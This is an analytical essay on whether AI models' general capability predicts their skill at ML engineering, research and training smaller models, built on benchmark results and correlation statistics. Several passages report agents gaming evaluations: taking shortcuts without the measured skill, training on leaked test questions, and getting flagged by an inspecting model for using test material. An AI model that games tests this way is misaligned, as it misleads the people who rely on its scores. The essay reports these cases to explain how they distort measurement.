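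Testers must also allow every model the same number of attempts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of single attempts at a set of machine-learning competitions. When it had eight attempts at each, it did well enough at least once in 34.1% of the competitions. A study that mixed the two kinds of score could rank one model above another only because it had more attempts.

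Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format rather than a skill. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, were often no more closely correlated than tests of different capabilities. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a subject. All of these tasks needed only a single reply, but the problem could easily be greater for research benchmarks, which tend to involve long runs at a command line. If research benchmarks formed their own factor, it might reflect skill at such runs rather than skill at research. To rule this out, the table needs to include agentic benchmarks unrelated to research, and the research benchmarks must still form a factor separate from them.

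Finally, an agent can score well without the skill that a benchmark is meant to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, 2026) used a language model to search the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts, then checked the model's findings against the records. In one task, an agent had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. It got full marks by writing down the best known design, which is public, and showed no sign of having searched for a design itself.

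Shortcuts can bias a loading in either direction. If generally stronger models are also better at finding shortcuts, research scores will correlate with general capability more strongly than research skill does. If finding a shortcut is mostly luck, shortcuts add noise to the scores and weaken that correlation.

### Why most scores support only a ranking

Even a perfect test of this kind would not show that research skill grows in proportion to general capability, because the ECI has neither a real zero nor equal steps. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which seems to make GPT-5 about 15% more capable. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, the index would fit the benchmark scores equally well, but GPT-5 would seem 67% more capable.

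It is harder to show that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. The size of a step depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch AI uses, and the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that curves of other shapes could fit the data equally well but space the models differently. Epoch AI accepts that the slope of the index over time has no absolute meaning but holds that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. The essay disputes the second claim because newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply than older ones, which could make steady improvement look like acceleration.

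METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, does have a real zero and a real unit, because METR measures task length in human working time. But an extra hour need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have advanced AI more than all earlier progress. The essay suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case each doubling of the horizon would be an equal gain in ability.

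None of these changes of scale affects rankings, but they can change the results of ordinary correlations and factor analyses. When Zhu replaced the twelve benchmarks' scores with ranks, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, even though no model's performance had changed. A rank correlation is therefore the safest measure for most of the available data. It can show that generally stronger models tend to be better at research, but not how much better.

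## Do generally stronger models do better at ML engineering and in research environments?

Models with stronger general capabilities tend to be better at ML engineering. The same seems to be true in open-ended research environments, but there is much less evidence, because one attempt can take a day on an expensive processor and testers have compared only a handful of models.

### WeirdML and unfamiliar data

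WeirdML has 17 small machine-learning problems that standard approaches seldom solve. In one, each example is a set of 512 points on a plane. Some trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 such examples to name the shape. In an easy version, the shape always has the same position and size, so the program can learn where a square's corners usually fall. In a hard version, the shape can appear anywhere, at any angle and size, and most models' programs do little better than guessing. Details of only six tasks are public, so that models are unlikely to have read about the others in training.

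In WeirdML, the model submits a program, and the test software runs it for up to two minutes on one graphics processor. The model then gets back the program's output and its accuracy on the test data. In each attempt at a task, the model has five submissions, and the best one counts. Most models attempt each task at least five times because results vary a lot between attempts. WeirdML is a fairly pure test of engineering because its author has already chosen the problem, the data and the metric.

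In Epoch AI's analysis, WeirdML has a weight of 0.26 on the first component, between GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.30), and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software (0.23). The second component separates tasks such as operating a computer from vision and advanced mathematics. Seven benchmarks make up more than 80% of it, and WeirdML is not one of them, so what WeirdML has in common with other tests seems to be mostly the general capability captured by the first component.

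An informal 2026 analysis used a different method to group 27 of the benchmarks in Epoch's data, treating two benchmarks as close if the models that took both had similar standings on them. WeirdML fell into a mixed group with hard mathematics, visual puzzles and long software tasks, which the analyst regarded as leftovers. When that group was split further, WeirdML remained with a version of SWE-bench in which models work only through a terminal. This fits the idea that WeirdML mostly measures coding, but the analyst called the work a rough first pass. Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and other ways of grouping them gave different results. WeirdML was also apparently the only test devoted to machine learning, so the analysis could not have found a separate group of machine-learning research benchmarks.

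*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) converts the scores into time horizons like METR's. The horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. In a list of ten models, each newer model has a longer horizon than the one before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which fix the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 130 and 150, have horizons of 1.9 and 14.5 hours. Engineering skill and general capability have therefore risen together. The number of hours is much less certain, because language models estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has timed people doing them.

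Gaps between leading models depend a good deal on the format of the test. On standard WeirdML, GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 76.4%. In another WeirdML experiment, both models ran inside coding agents, which could explore the training data and try out ideas before submitting. GPT-5.5 rose to 88.3% and Opus 4.7 to 87.9%, so the gap shrank from 8.5 points to 0.4. The agents rarely beat any model's previous best score on a task, but they came close to it much more consistently. Part of the original gap therefore came from how reliably each model writes working code without running it, and the agent software largely made up for that difference.

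Two good agents also have little room to score far apart, because the best scores that any model has reached on each task average 92.3%. Both agents sometimes trained a network in advance and pasted its weights into the submission, which got around the two-minute limit on training. The rules allow this, and it rarely produced a record score, but it means that the two formats don't test quite the same thing.

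### Kaggle medals and human experts

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent gets the data and a problem description, trains a model and submits its predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have won one against the original human entrants. In a competition with a thousand or more teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver a place in the top 5%.

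OpenAI's first results broadly matched the models' general ranking at the time. In the same scaffold, o1-preview won medals in about 17% of attempts, GPT-4o in about 9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 8% and Llama 3.1 405B in about 3%. But the scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o fell from about 9% to about 4% in a second scaffold and about 1% in a third, a larger relative drop than the one between o1-preview and Llama.

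RE-Bench, which the testing organisation METR also released in 2024, is closer to open-ended research. Its seven research environments include problems such as speeding up a program that runs on graphics processors or repairing a damaged language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution written by an expert. METR had dozens of human experts attempt the same problems for eight hours each, and about a quarter of their attempts scored 1 or more.

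Whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents improved quickly at first and then gained little from extra time. If models differ in how well they use extra time, their ranking could also depend on the time limit, so a loading for research skill estimated from two-hour runs might not apply to longer projects.

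### Forecasting research scores from general capability

If research skill follows general capability closely, a general score should be enough to predict how well a model does on research tasks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to make such predictions for RE-Bench and two other agentic benchmarks. They considered two measures of general capability. PC-1 is the first principal component of scores on a set of ordinary benchmarks. The other is an Elo rating, which the website Chatbot Arena calculates from people's votes on which of two models replied better. Their forecast uses a straight line to get from release date to general capability, then an S-shaped curve to get from general capability to the benchmark score.

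They first checked the method on 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. They sorted the models into four groups by release date and used the earlier groups to predict the later groups' scores. They calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting.

| Used to predict a model's benchmark score | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
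| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

A model's general capability thus predicted its scores more than twice as accurately as its release date did, so general capability captures more than how new a model is. The full forecast, which used release date to predict general capability and general capability to predict scores, had a typical error for leading models of 8.2 points with PC-1 and 9.5 points with Elo.

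None of the six benchmarks involves an agent or any AI research, so these errors are little evidence of how accurate the RE-Bench forecast will be. That forecast also rests on far less data. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench results from METR for just eight models, and they used only Elo because many leading models had no scores on the benchmarks behind PC-1. They could not check the curve against later models as they had with the other benchmarks. They predicted an average score of 0.73 by January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

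The forecast is a weak test of the link because its interval spans nearly eight years and is very unlikely to be wrong. The prediction of 0.73 is also hard to check, because METR has since added the RE-Bench tasks to the larger set it uses to measure time horizon, and that measure does not include a separate average for them.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified used more data, including tests of 17 models in one simple scaffold and results from the public leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems by January 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the prediction was somewhat high but within the range of error that Pimpale and colleagues had found on the older benchmarks. A general rating can therefore give a usable forecast for software engineering, which shares a lot with ML engineering, but it is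 still unclear whether it can do the same for open-ended research.

### The same model with better choices

AIRS-Bench, a test from 2026, has 20 tasks drawn from published machine-learning papers in areas such as language modelling, bioinformatics and forecasting. The agent gets a dataset and 24 hours on one H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, but no starter code. It has to come up with an approach, train a model and submit predictions for test data whose answers it can't see.

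A score of 0 on a task is the worst result among the agents tested, and a score of 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the error raises the score by the same amount. Suppose the worst agent on a task gets 50% of the answers right and the best published method gets 95%. An agent that gets 90% right has cut the error from 50% to 10%, so it scores 0.70. On a linear scale it would score 0.89.

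In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran one model, the freely available Qwen3.6-27B, in several versions of the same scaffold. At each step, the basic version proposes a change to the code and runs it, and it averaged 0.684. In a second version, the model proposes 15 changes, compares them without running them, and then runs only the most promising, which raised the average to 0.711. A third version tests candidates in small pilot experiments before choosing, and it averaged 0.729.

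The model's weights, and therefore its general capability, were the same throughout, so a difference of 0.045 between two models on AIRS-Bench could come entirely from their scaffolds. But even when Foster and colleagues ran all the candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra computing time, the average rose only to 0.748. To get much closer to 1, the agent would need better candidates, which depends more on the model.

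Foster and colleagues repeated every task ten times, so testing each version of the scaffold took 200 processors a full day. Comparing a hundred models this way would take 480,000 processor-hours. Fewer repeats would take less computing time but make the scores noisier.

### Ten agents that study another model

*SAEScientist-Bench* tests a different kind of research, working out what happens inside a language model. The agent works with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. The agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072 features of Gemma 2, a small Google model. It writes test sentences, sees which features respond and submits one. A careful agent also tries English sentences about the Portuguese language, because a feature that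 responds to those may be detecting the topic rather than the language.

The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways. Prominence measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept relative to all other features, and compares this with the result for a feature chosen by an expert. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Steering measures how far boosting the feature pushes Gemma's writing towards the concept. For example, boosting the feature that the model GLM-5.2 had chosen for clinical reports made Gemma introduce itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

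| Agent | Overall | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | – |
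| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | – |

The rank correlation of 0.80 with general capability is based on the four models that have an index score in the table, and it could easily be due to chance. It leaves out Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score. If Kimi K3's index score were above those of the other four, adding it would raise the correlation to 0.90. If it were below them, the correlation would drop to −0.10. Because one more model could change the result that much, it is very weak evidence for or against a link.

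The three parts of the benchmark also rank the agents differently. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation is 0.88 between prominence and selectivity but only 0.44 between prominence and steering, which is low enough to arise by chance with so few agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, ranks third in steering and eighth in prominence. These differences in ranking may explain why the correlation with the general index is 1.00 for selectivity and only 0.40 for each of the other two parts, although four models are too few to establish that the correlations differ between parts.

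Some of the disagreement is noise. Each agent did every task three times and chose the same feature all three times on only 20% to 55% of the tasks. If agents were scored on their best attempt instead of their average, GLM-5.2 would rise from seventh to fourth in steering. The agents also ran in different scaffolds (OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, Cursor for the rest), which may partly explain Sol's low overall score.

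### Are agentic skills unrelated to general ones?

*APTBench* found weak and mostly negative correlations between general and agentic benchmarks, which seems to contradict all of this. The agentic benchmarks tested fixing software, working at a command line and dealing with simulated customers. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

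The general scores come from base models, before post-training, while the agentic scores come from the assistants that developers later made from them. Much of a model's skill with tools comes from post-training, so two base models with equal exam results can easily become assistants of very different quality. The comparison shows that exam results before post-training are a poor guide to agentic skill after it, but not that the two skills are unrelated in a finished model.

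The general scores were also bunched together, with most models between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on the school arithmetic test, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. If the true correlation across all models were 0.85, and a sample covered only a tenth of the usual spread in general scores, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.16. With a dozen models, roughly the number in *APTBench*, the sample correlation would then be negative about three times in ten. The correlations for different pairs of benchmarks are also not independent, because they all use the same few models, so one unusual model can turn several of them negative at once.

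The questions in *APTBench* test this explanation more directly. The paper turns records of agents' work into questions that base models can answer, about 60% of them on software engineering and the rest on web research. It gives results for 14 base models, ranging from 1.7 billion to a trillion weights.

| Models compared | Correlation between software and web-research scores |
|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.92 |
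| The nine largest | 0.77 |
| The four best at software | −0.81 |

Every row uses the same questions and scores; only the choice of models changes. The last figure is due mostly to one model, Kimi K2, which came first in software and fifth in web research. Across the whole range of models the two skills are very closely correlated, but someone who tested only those four might have concluded that they conflict.

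Saturation and a narrow sample can therefore explain weak correlations and some negative ones, but perhaps not everything in *APTBench*. Its own questions predicted the assistants' results on SWE-bench Verified much better than the general tests did. Part of the reason is that many of its software questions come from SWE-bench problems. The web-research questions have no such connection, yet they also correlated strongly with SWE-bench. They may measure an ability specific to agentic work, or they may be a harder general test that models have not yet saturated. Giving the same base models harder general tests would help distinguish these explanations. None of the agentic benchmarks in the comparison involves machine-learning research, so even if the questions do measure an agentic ability, it would not amount to a research ability.

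### How much the comparisons across models can support

The link between general capability and ML engineering is reasonably well established. In a dataset with many models and many kinds of test, WeirdML's weight on the first component is similar to those of science questions and software repair. The first results from MLE-bench are consistent with this. But most of the evidence spans several years of releases, so it applies better to comparisons between an old model and a new one than between two models released around the same time.

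Too few models have been tested in research environments to tell whether their scores there are moderately or very strongly linked to general capability. Even if ten models showed a correlation of 0.8 between research and general scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95. With four models and the same correlation, it would run from about −0.7 to almost 1. The general scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 Pro at 150.5 on its index, with a range from 147.4 to 157.3, so the index can't reliably order models only a few points apart.

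There is no good evidence here that research skill is a factor separate from general capability, but nobody has yet tested this properly. For now, a large gap in general capability is a good reason to expect a gap in engineering skill. Anyone choosing between two leading models for research would still have to try both on research tasks, preferably several times and in the software they will use.

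## Can models that score well in general also train models?

Across a wide range of models, those with stronger general capabilities are usually better at training small models. Among the leading models, however, general scores poorly predict which one will train models best, and changing the scaffold can affect results more than changing the model. Most of this evidence comes from PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a model much smaller than the one it runs on. Training a smaller model is only one of three activities that people call self-improvement, and general capability may not help equally with all three.

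### Small models, own outputs and own scaffolds

An agent that trains a smaller model, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the Google model, works much like a machine-learning engineer. The smaller model may improve a great deal, but the agent's own weights and scaffold don't change, so the agent is no better at training the next model.

A model can also learn from its own outputs. It answers many questions, keeps the answers that seem best, and trains on those. It needs some ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones, but no engineering skill, because people can write the training program in advance.

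Rewriting a scaffold does not change the model's weights. For example, an agent that keeps running out of time could add a clock check after every command, and the change would help on its next run. This mostly takes software engineering skill and some judgment about which changes are worth making.

### What a PostTrainBench score means

PostTrainBench has 28 tasks, each pairing one of four base models with one of seven tests. The base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Two are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the others are Google's Gemma 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The tests cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, short programs, function calling, creative writing and health advice. For each task, the agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, with internet access but no starter code or data.

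The agent may not train on the test questions, change the test software or submit a different model. Another language model inspects each run, and if the agent broke a rule, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

Rank and colleagues average each test's results over the four base models and then combine the seven tests in a weighted average. The weight of a test depends on how far the untrained models are from the official instruction-tuned versions, which the developers trained themselves:

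weight of a test ∝ 1 / (official score − untrained score)

In function calling, the official versions score 85.0% and the untrained ones 1.5%, so the gap is wide and the weight is only 0.07. In competition mathematics, the scores are 29.2% and 1.7%, and the weight is 0.23. As a result, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same number of points. Overall, the untrained models score 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, so the formula amounts to this:

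score = 7.5 + 43.6 × average share of the gap closed

The best agent in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, so on average it closed 36% of the gap. It closed 89% of the gap in function calling, 61% in science and 9% in creative writing.

The 61% in science is less impressive than it looks, because Opus 4.6 raised the small models from 8.5% to 25.5% on a test where blind guessing gives 25%. It had mainly taught them to answer in a form that the test software could mark. Even without training, base models do much better if the prompt includes a few worked examples. They scored 18.1% overall this way, more than most of the agents achieved by training them.

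The agents' advantage over worked examples came almost entirely from the function-calling test. On the other six tests, weighted in the same proportions, the best agent (GPT-5.4) and the untrained models with worked examples both averaged 19.4%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching small models to follow instructions and formats. Much higher scores would probably require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or having a stronger model teach the small one.

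Newer agents have passed 30%. *TrainExplorer* takes its results for ordinary agents from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best of these agents is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.2% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% and Kimi K3 scored 32.0%, both in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 31.5% when function calling is excluded, so its training improves small models more than a few worked examples would.

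The official 51.1% is not an upper limit, and it is not directly comparable with the agent's score. Developers spend thousands of processor-hours on one general-purpose model, whereas the agent trains a separate model for each test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89% in function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's version can also hold a conversation, but nobody checked whether the agent's could.

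### How function calling affects the ranking

In a function-calling test, the model gets a request and a description of a function, and must write the exact call. If a user wants a table for four at 7 p.m., the model must put 4 in the guests field and 19:00 in the time field, with no extra text. A small model can learn this in a few hours, but it scores almost nothing if it gets the format slightly wrong.

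Agents tend to succeed or fail completely. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% in Codex, with a standard deviation of 51 points, partly because a file labelled "train" on Hugging Face contains the test questions. Codex Max often trained on that file, and any run in which the inspecting model detects this gets the untrained model's score.

Although function calling has the smallest weight of the seven tests, it accounted for over a third of Opus 4.6's improvement. It can also change which agent scores best. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94.4% in function calling and Kimi K3 only 9.7%. Without this test, Kimi K3 would lead GPT-5.6 Sol by 33.8% to 31.5%.

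The penalty for breaking the rules also makes the ranking harder to interpret. The inspection flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of its 84 runs, more than any other agent, and eight of those cases were in short programs. Its score of 23.2% therefore probably understates how well it can train a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, had no such cases.

### Five leading models, then fourteen

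Five of the best models in the first results had very similar general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column leaves out function calling and keeps the relative weights of the other tests.

| Model | ECI | PostTrainBench (± standard deviation) | Without function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 20.2 ± 2.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 17.8 ± 3.6 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 23.2 ± 1.8 | 18.9 |
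| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 16.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares a model's place in one ranking with its place in the other. If *d* is the difference between the two places and *n* is the number of models, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

GPT-5.4 ranks first in ECI and third in PostTrainBench, so its *d* is 2 and its d² is 4. The other four models, in the order of the table, have d² values of 9, 4, 4 and 1. The sum is 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. On this evidence, general capability would be unrelated to the ability to train a model.

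The result is very fragile, though. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro are only 0.3 points apart on PostTrainBench, and swapping their places would raise the correlation to 0.2. Leaving out function calling would raise it to about 0.4. The error bars overlap for most pairs of models. The largest difference is 5.4 points, between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, but each agent had only three runs per task, so two equally good agents would show a gap that large about one time in ten.

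The ECI ranking is no more certain. Epoch AI gives each of the five models an uncertainty range nine to eleven points wide, but their scores differ by at most three points. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the strongest model could handle tasks only about one and a half times as long as the weakest.

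Adding three weaker models to the five leading ones raises the correlation between ECI and PostTrainBench score from −0.1 to 0.64. GLM-4.7 has an ECI of 143.8 and scored 7.5%, Qwen3-Max has 144.2 and scored 7.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking has 146.1 and scored 7.2%. These three rank in opposite order on the two measures, but the correlation rises because all five leading models score higher than all three on both. The five leading models alone do not show this relationship because they cover too narrow a range of capability.

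Six more models from the first results have a published ECI: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. Across all 14 models, the correlation is 0.88 (95% interval about 0.65 to 0.96).

The models' ages explain little of this correlation. All 14 came out between September 2025 and March 2026, and the correlation is still about 0.82 after adjusting for release date. Better software for the stronger models doesn't fully explain it either, since the correlation is 0.89 among the seven of the 14 that have a result in the same open-source scaffold, OpenCode. Those seven don't include GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which did badly in OpenCode. If its ECI is close to that of GPT-5.1 (149.8), including it would lower the correlation to about 0.76.

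The ECI includes PostTrainBench, which accounts for a little of the agreement between them. Still, this is the best evidence so far from any research environment, and it suggests a strong link between general capability and skill at training models across a wide range of ability.

### Models that don't fit the pattern

Kimi K2 Thinking is less of an exception than it first seemed. Artificial Analysis had ranked it just behind GPT-5, but its ECI is close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) and GLM-5 (146.5), which scored 9.9% and 13.9% on PostTrainBench. A model at that level would be expected to do only slightly better than the untrained baseline. Epoch AI also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which the public can download, optimise them more aggressively for benchmarks, so both of Kimi K2 Thinking's general scores may be somewhat too high.

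Kimi's scores on the individual tests also suggest that it often failed to finish the job. On five of the seven tests, its score matches that of the untrained models to one decimal place, which real training would almost never produce. Most likely, these runs left no valid model or broke the rules, and so received the untrained score. GLM-4.7 matches the untrained score on the same five tests. Many of Qwen3-Max's runs stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without leaving usable weights. At this level, PostTrainBench seems to measure whether an agent can finish a long project, rather than how well it trains models.

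GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, departs from the pattern in the other direction. Its ECI of 152.7 is six points below GPT-5.5's, but in *TrainExplorer*'s list of ordinary agents it scored 31.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.2%. Adding GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the other 14 models gives a correlation of 0.84. Among these 18 models, GLM-5.2 ranks 11th on ECI and second on PostTrainBench.

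GLM-5.2 may be better at training models than its general capability would suggest. But it came out after PostTrainBench, so its developers could have prepared it for tasks like the benchmark's. GLM-5.2 and the model it is compared with also ran in different scaffolds, and their ECI ranges overlap.

### How much of the skill is in the scaffold?

Different models can score very differently in the same scaffold. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Qwen3-Max 7.4%. The scaffold can matter just as much, as the drop in GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score in OpenCode showed, although Gemini 3 Pro lost only about three points when switched to OpenCode.

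In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when given written human experience. They had noticed that even strong agents made avoidable mistakes, such as formatting training examples incorrectly. AutoTrainess gives the agent rules and ready-made tools for each stage of the work. The agent must look at how the test presents its questions before preparing any data, train through one fixed program, and try a small run before a large one. After each evaluation, it must sort the main failures into problems with the data, the training or the answer format. It also keeps a log of every experiment.

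| Agent | Ordinary scaffold | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The weaker model gained the most. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash shrank from 7.6 points to 3.8. About half of that lead therefore seems to have come from knowing how to run such a project, which people could supply in writing.

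The gains for GPT-5.4 are less certain. The same agent without AutoTrainess scored 23.2% here but 20.2% in the original study, so repeating the experiment on a different type of processor changed the score by nearly as much as AutoTrainess did. The 7.5-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to explain as noise.

*TrainExplorer* addresses two other weaknesses of ordinary agents. They tend to settle on one training method early and then adjust only the details. They also change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer first lists possible strategies from a library of over 300 research papers. It then changes one part of the training process at a time and compares the result with the previous version.

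With the same model, GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code 31.7%. That 7.3-point gap is larger than the one between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. TrainExplorer's library and its rule of changing one thing at a time both seem to contribute. On the smallest base model, its score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the library and to 34.2% without the rule. TrainExplorer changed its training method or data source between 37.5% of successive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Such changes have more to do with choosing experiments than with engineering.

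The largest improvement was in GLM-4.7, one of the models that had stayed at the untrained baseline. Its score rose from 7.5% to 33.4%, slightly above that of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, when it used ANDES, a tool that generates training data to suit the task. The developers of ANDES reported this figure, and their test conditions may have differed from the original ones. Even so, such a large rise makes it very unlikely that GLM-4.7's first score reflected a fixed limit of the model.

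A correlation between general capability and PostTrainBench scores therefore describes how models perform with ordinary software. If good tools help weaker models most, as they did in AutoTrainess, the correlation could be lower among agents that all have such tools. Testing this would require running a wide range of models in AutoTrainess or TrainExplorer, but so far each has results for only one or two models.

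### Can a model learn from its own answers?

Some agents in PostTrainBench added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so that the small model learned from its own answers. In the first results only Claude models tried this, and Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, in a third of its tasks. The Claude models used it for mathematics, science and programming, where a program can check each answer.

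Without an automatic check, a model has to judge its own answers, and it can learn from them only if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, keeps a correct answer with probability *a*, and keeps a wrong one with probability *b*. Then:

share of kept answers that are correct = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

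A model that answers half of its questions correctly can filter its answers to build a training set. If it keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the training set is 75% correct, 25 percentage points better than the unfiltered answers, and training on it could improve the model. If it kept 90% of the wrong answers too, the training set would still be only 50% correct, and the model would learn nothing new about which answers are right.

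Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this gap in several families of models and found that a relative version of it grows steadily with the amount of computing power used in pre-training. The relative version matters because a better model has fewer errors left to remove. If a model is already right 90% of the time and judges its answers as well as the model in the example, filtering raises the share of correct answers to about 96%. The gain is only six points, but it removes about 64% of the errors, compared with 50% in the example.

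More computing power in pre-training also tends to raise general capability, so the result fits the idea that this kind of self-training becomes easier as models improve in general. But the evidence is indirect, because Song and colleagues compared the gap with computing power, not with a general capability factor.

The gap also depends on the subject. Checking a solution to a puzzle is often easier than finding one, but a model that misremembers a date will probably accept the same wrong date when checking. Repeating the process brings diminishing returns, because each round mainly removes errors the model can recognise, leaving a growing share that it can't.

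### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A coding agent's scaffold is a program, so the agent can edit it. Rank and colleagues mention one system that does this repeatedly, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such a system starts with one agent, which produces modified versions of itself. The system tests these versions on programming tasks and has some of them produce further versions. The language model stays the same throughout. The system has to decide which versions to build on, and the obvious choice is the ones with the highest test scores.

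The paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. Suppose one version fixes 50 of 100 software bugs, and the versions it produces fix 47, 48 and 49. Another fixes only 40, but the versions it produces fix 45, 55 and 60. A search based on each version's own score would build on the first and miss the better agents descended from the second. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates a version's potential from its descendants' results. On two programming benchmarks, it produced better agents than earlier methods and used less computing time.

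People designed AutoTrainess, but its results show how a promising change can look bad at first. On one of the base models, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% with no added tools, 20.2% with everything except the training tools, and 32.6% with the full set. An agent that added the tools one by one, with the training tools last, could easily have seen its score drop and given up before adding the ones that made the rest worthwhile. Yu and colleagues suggest that, without the training tools, the agent loses track of which trained model it should be testing.

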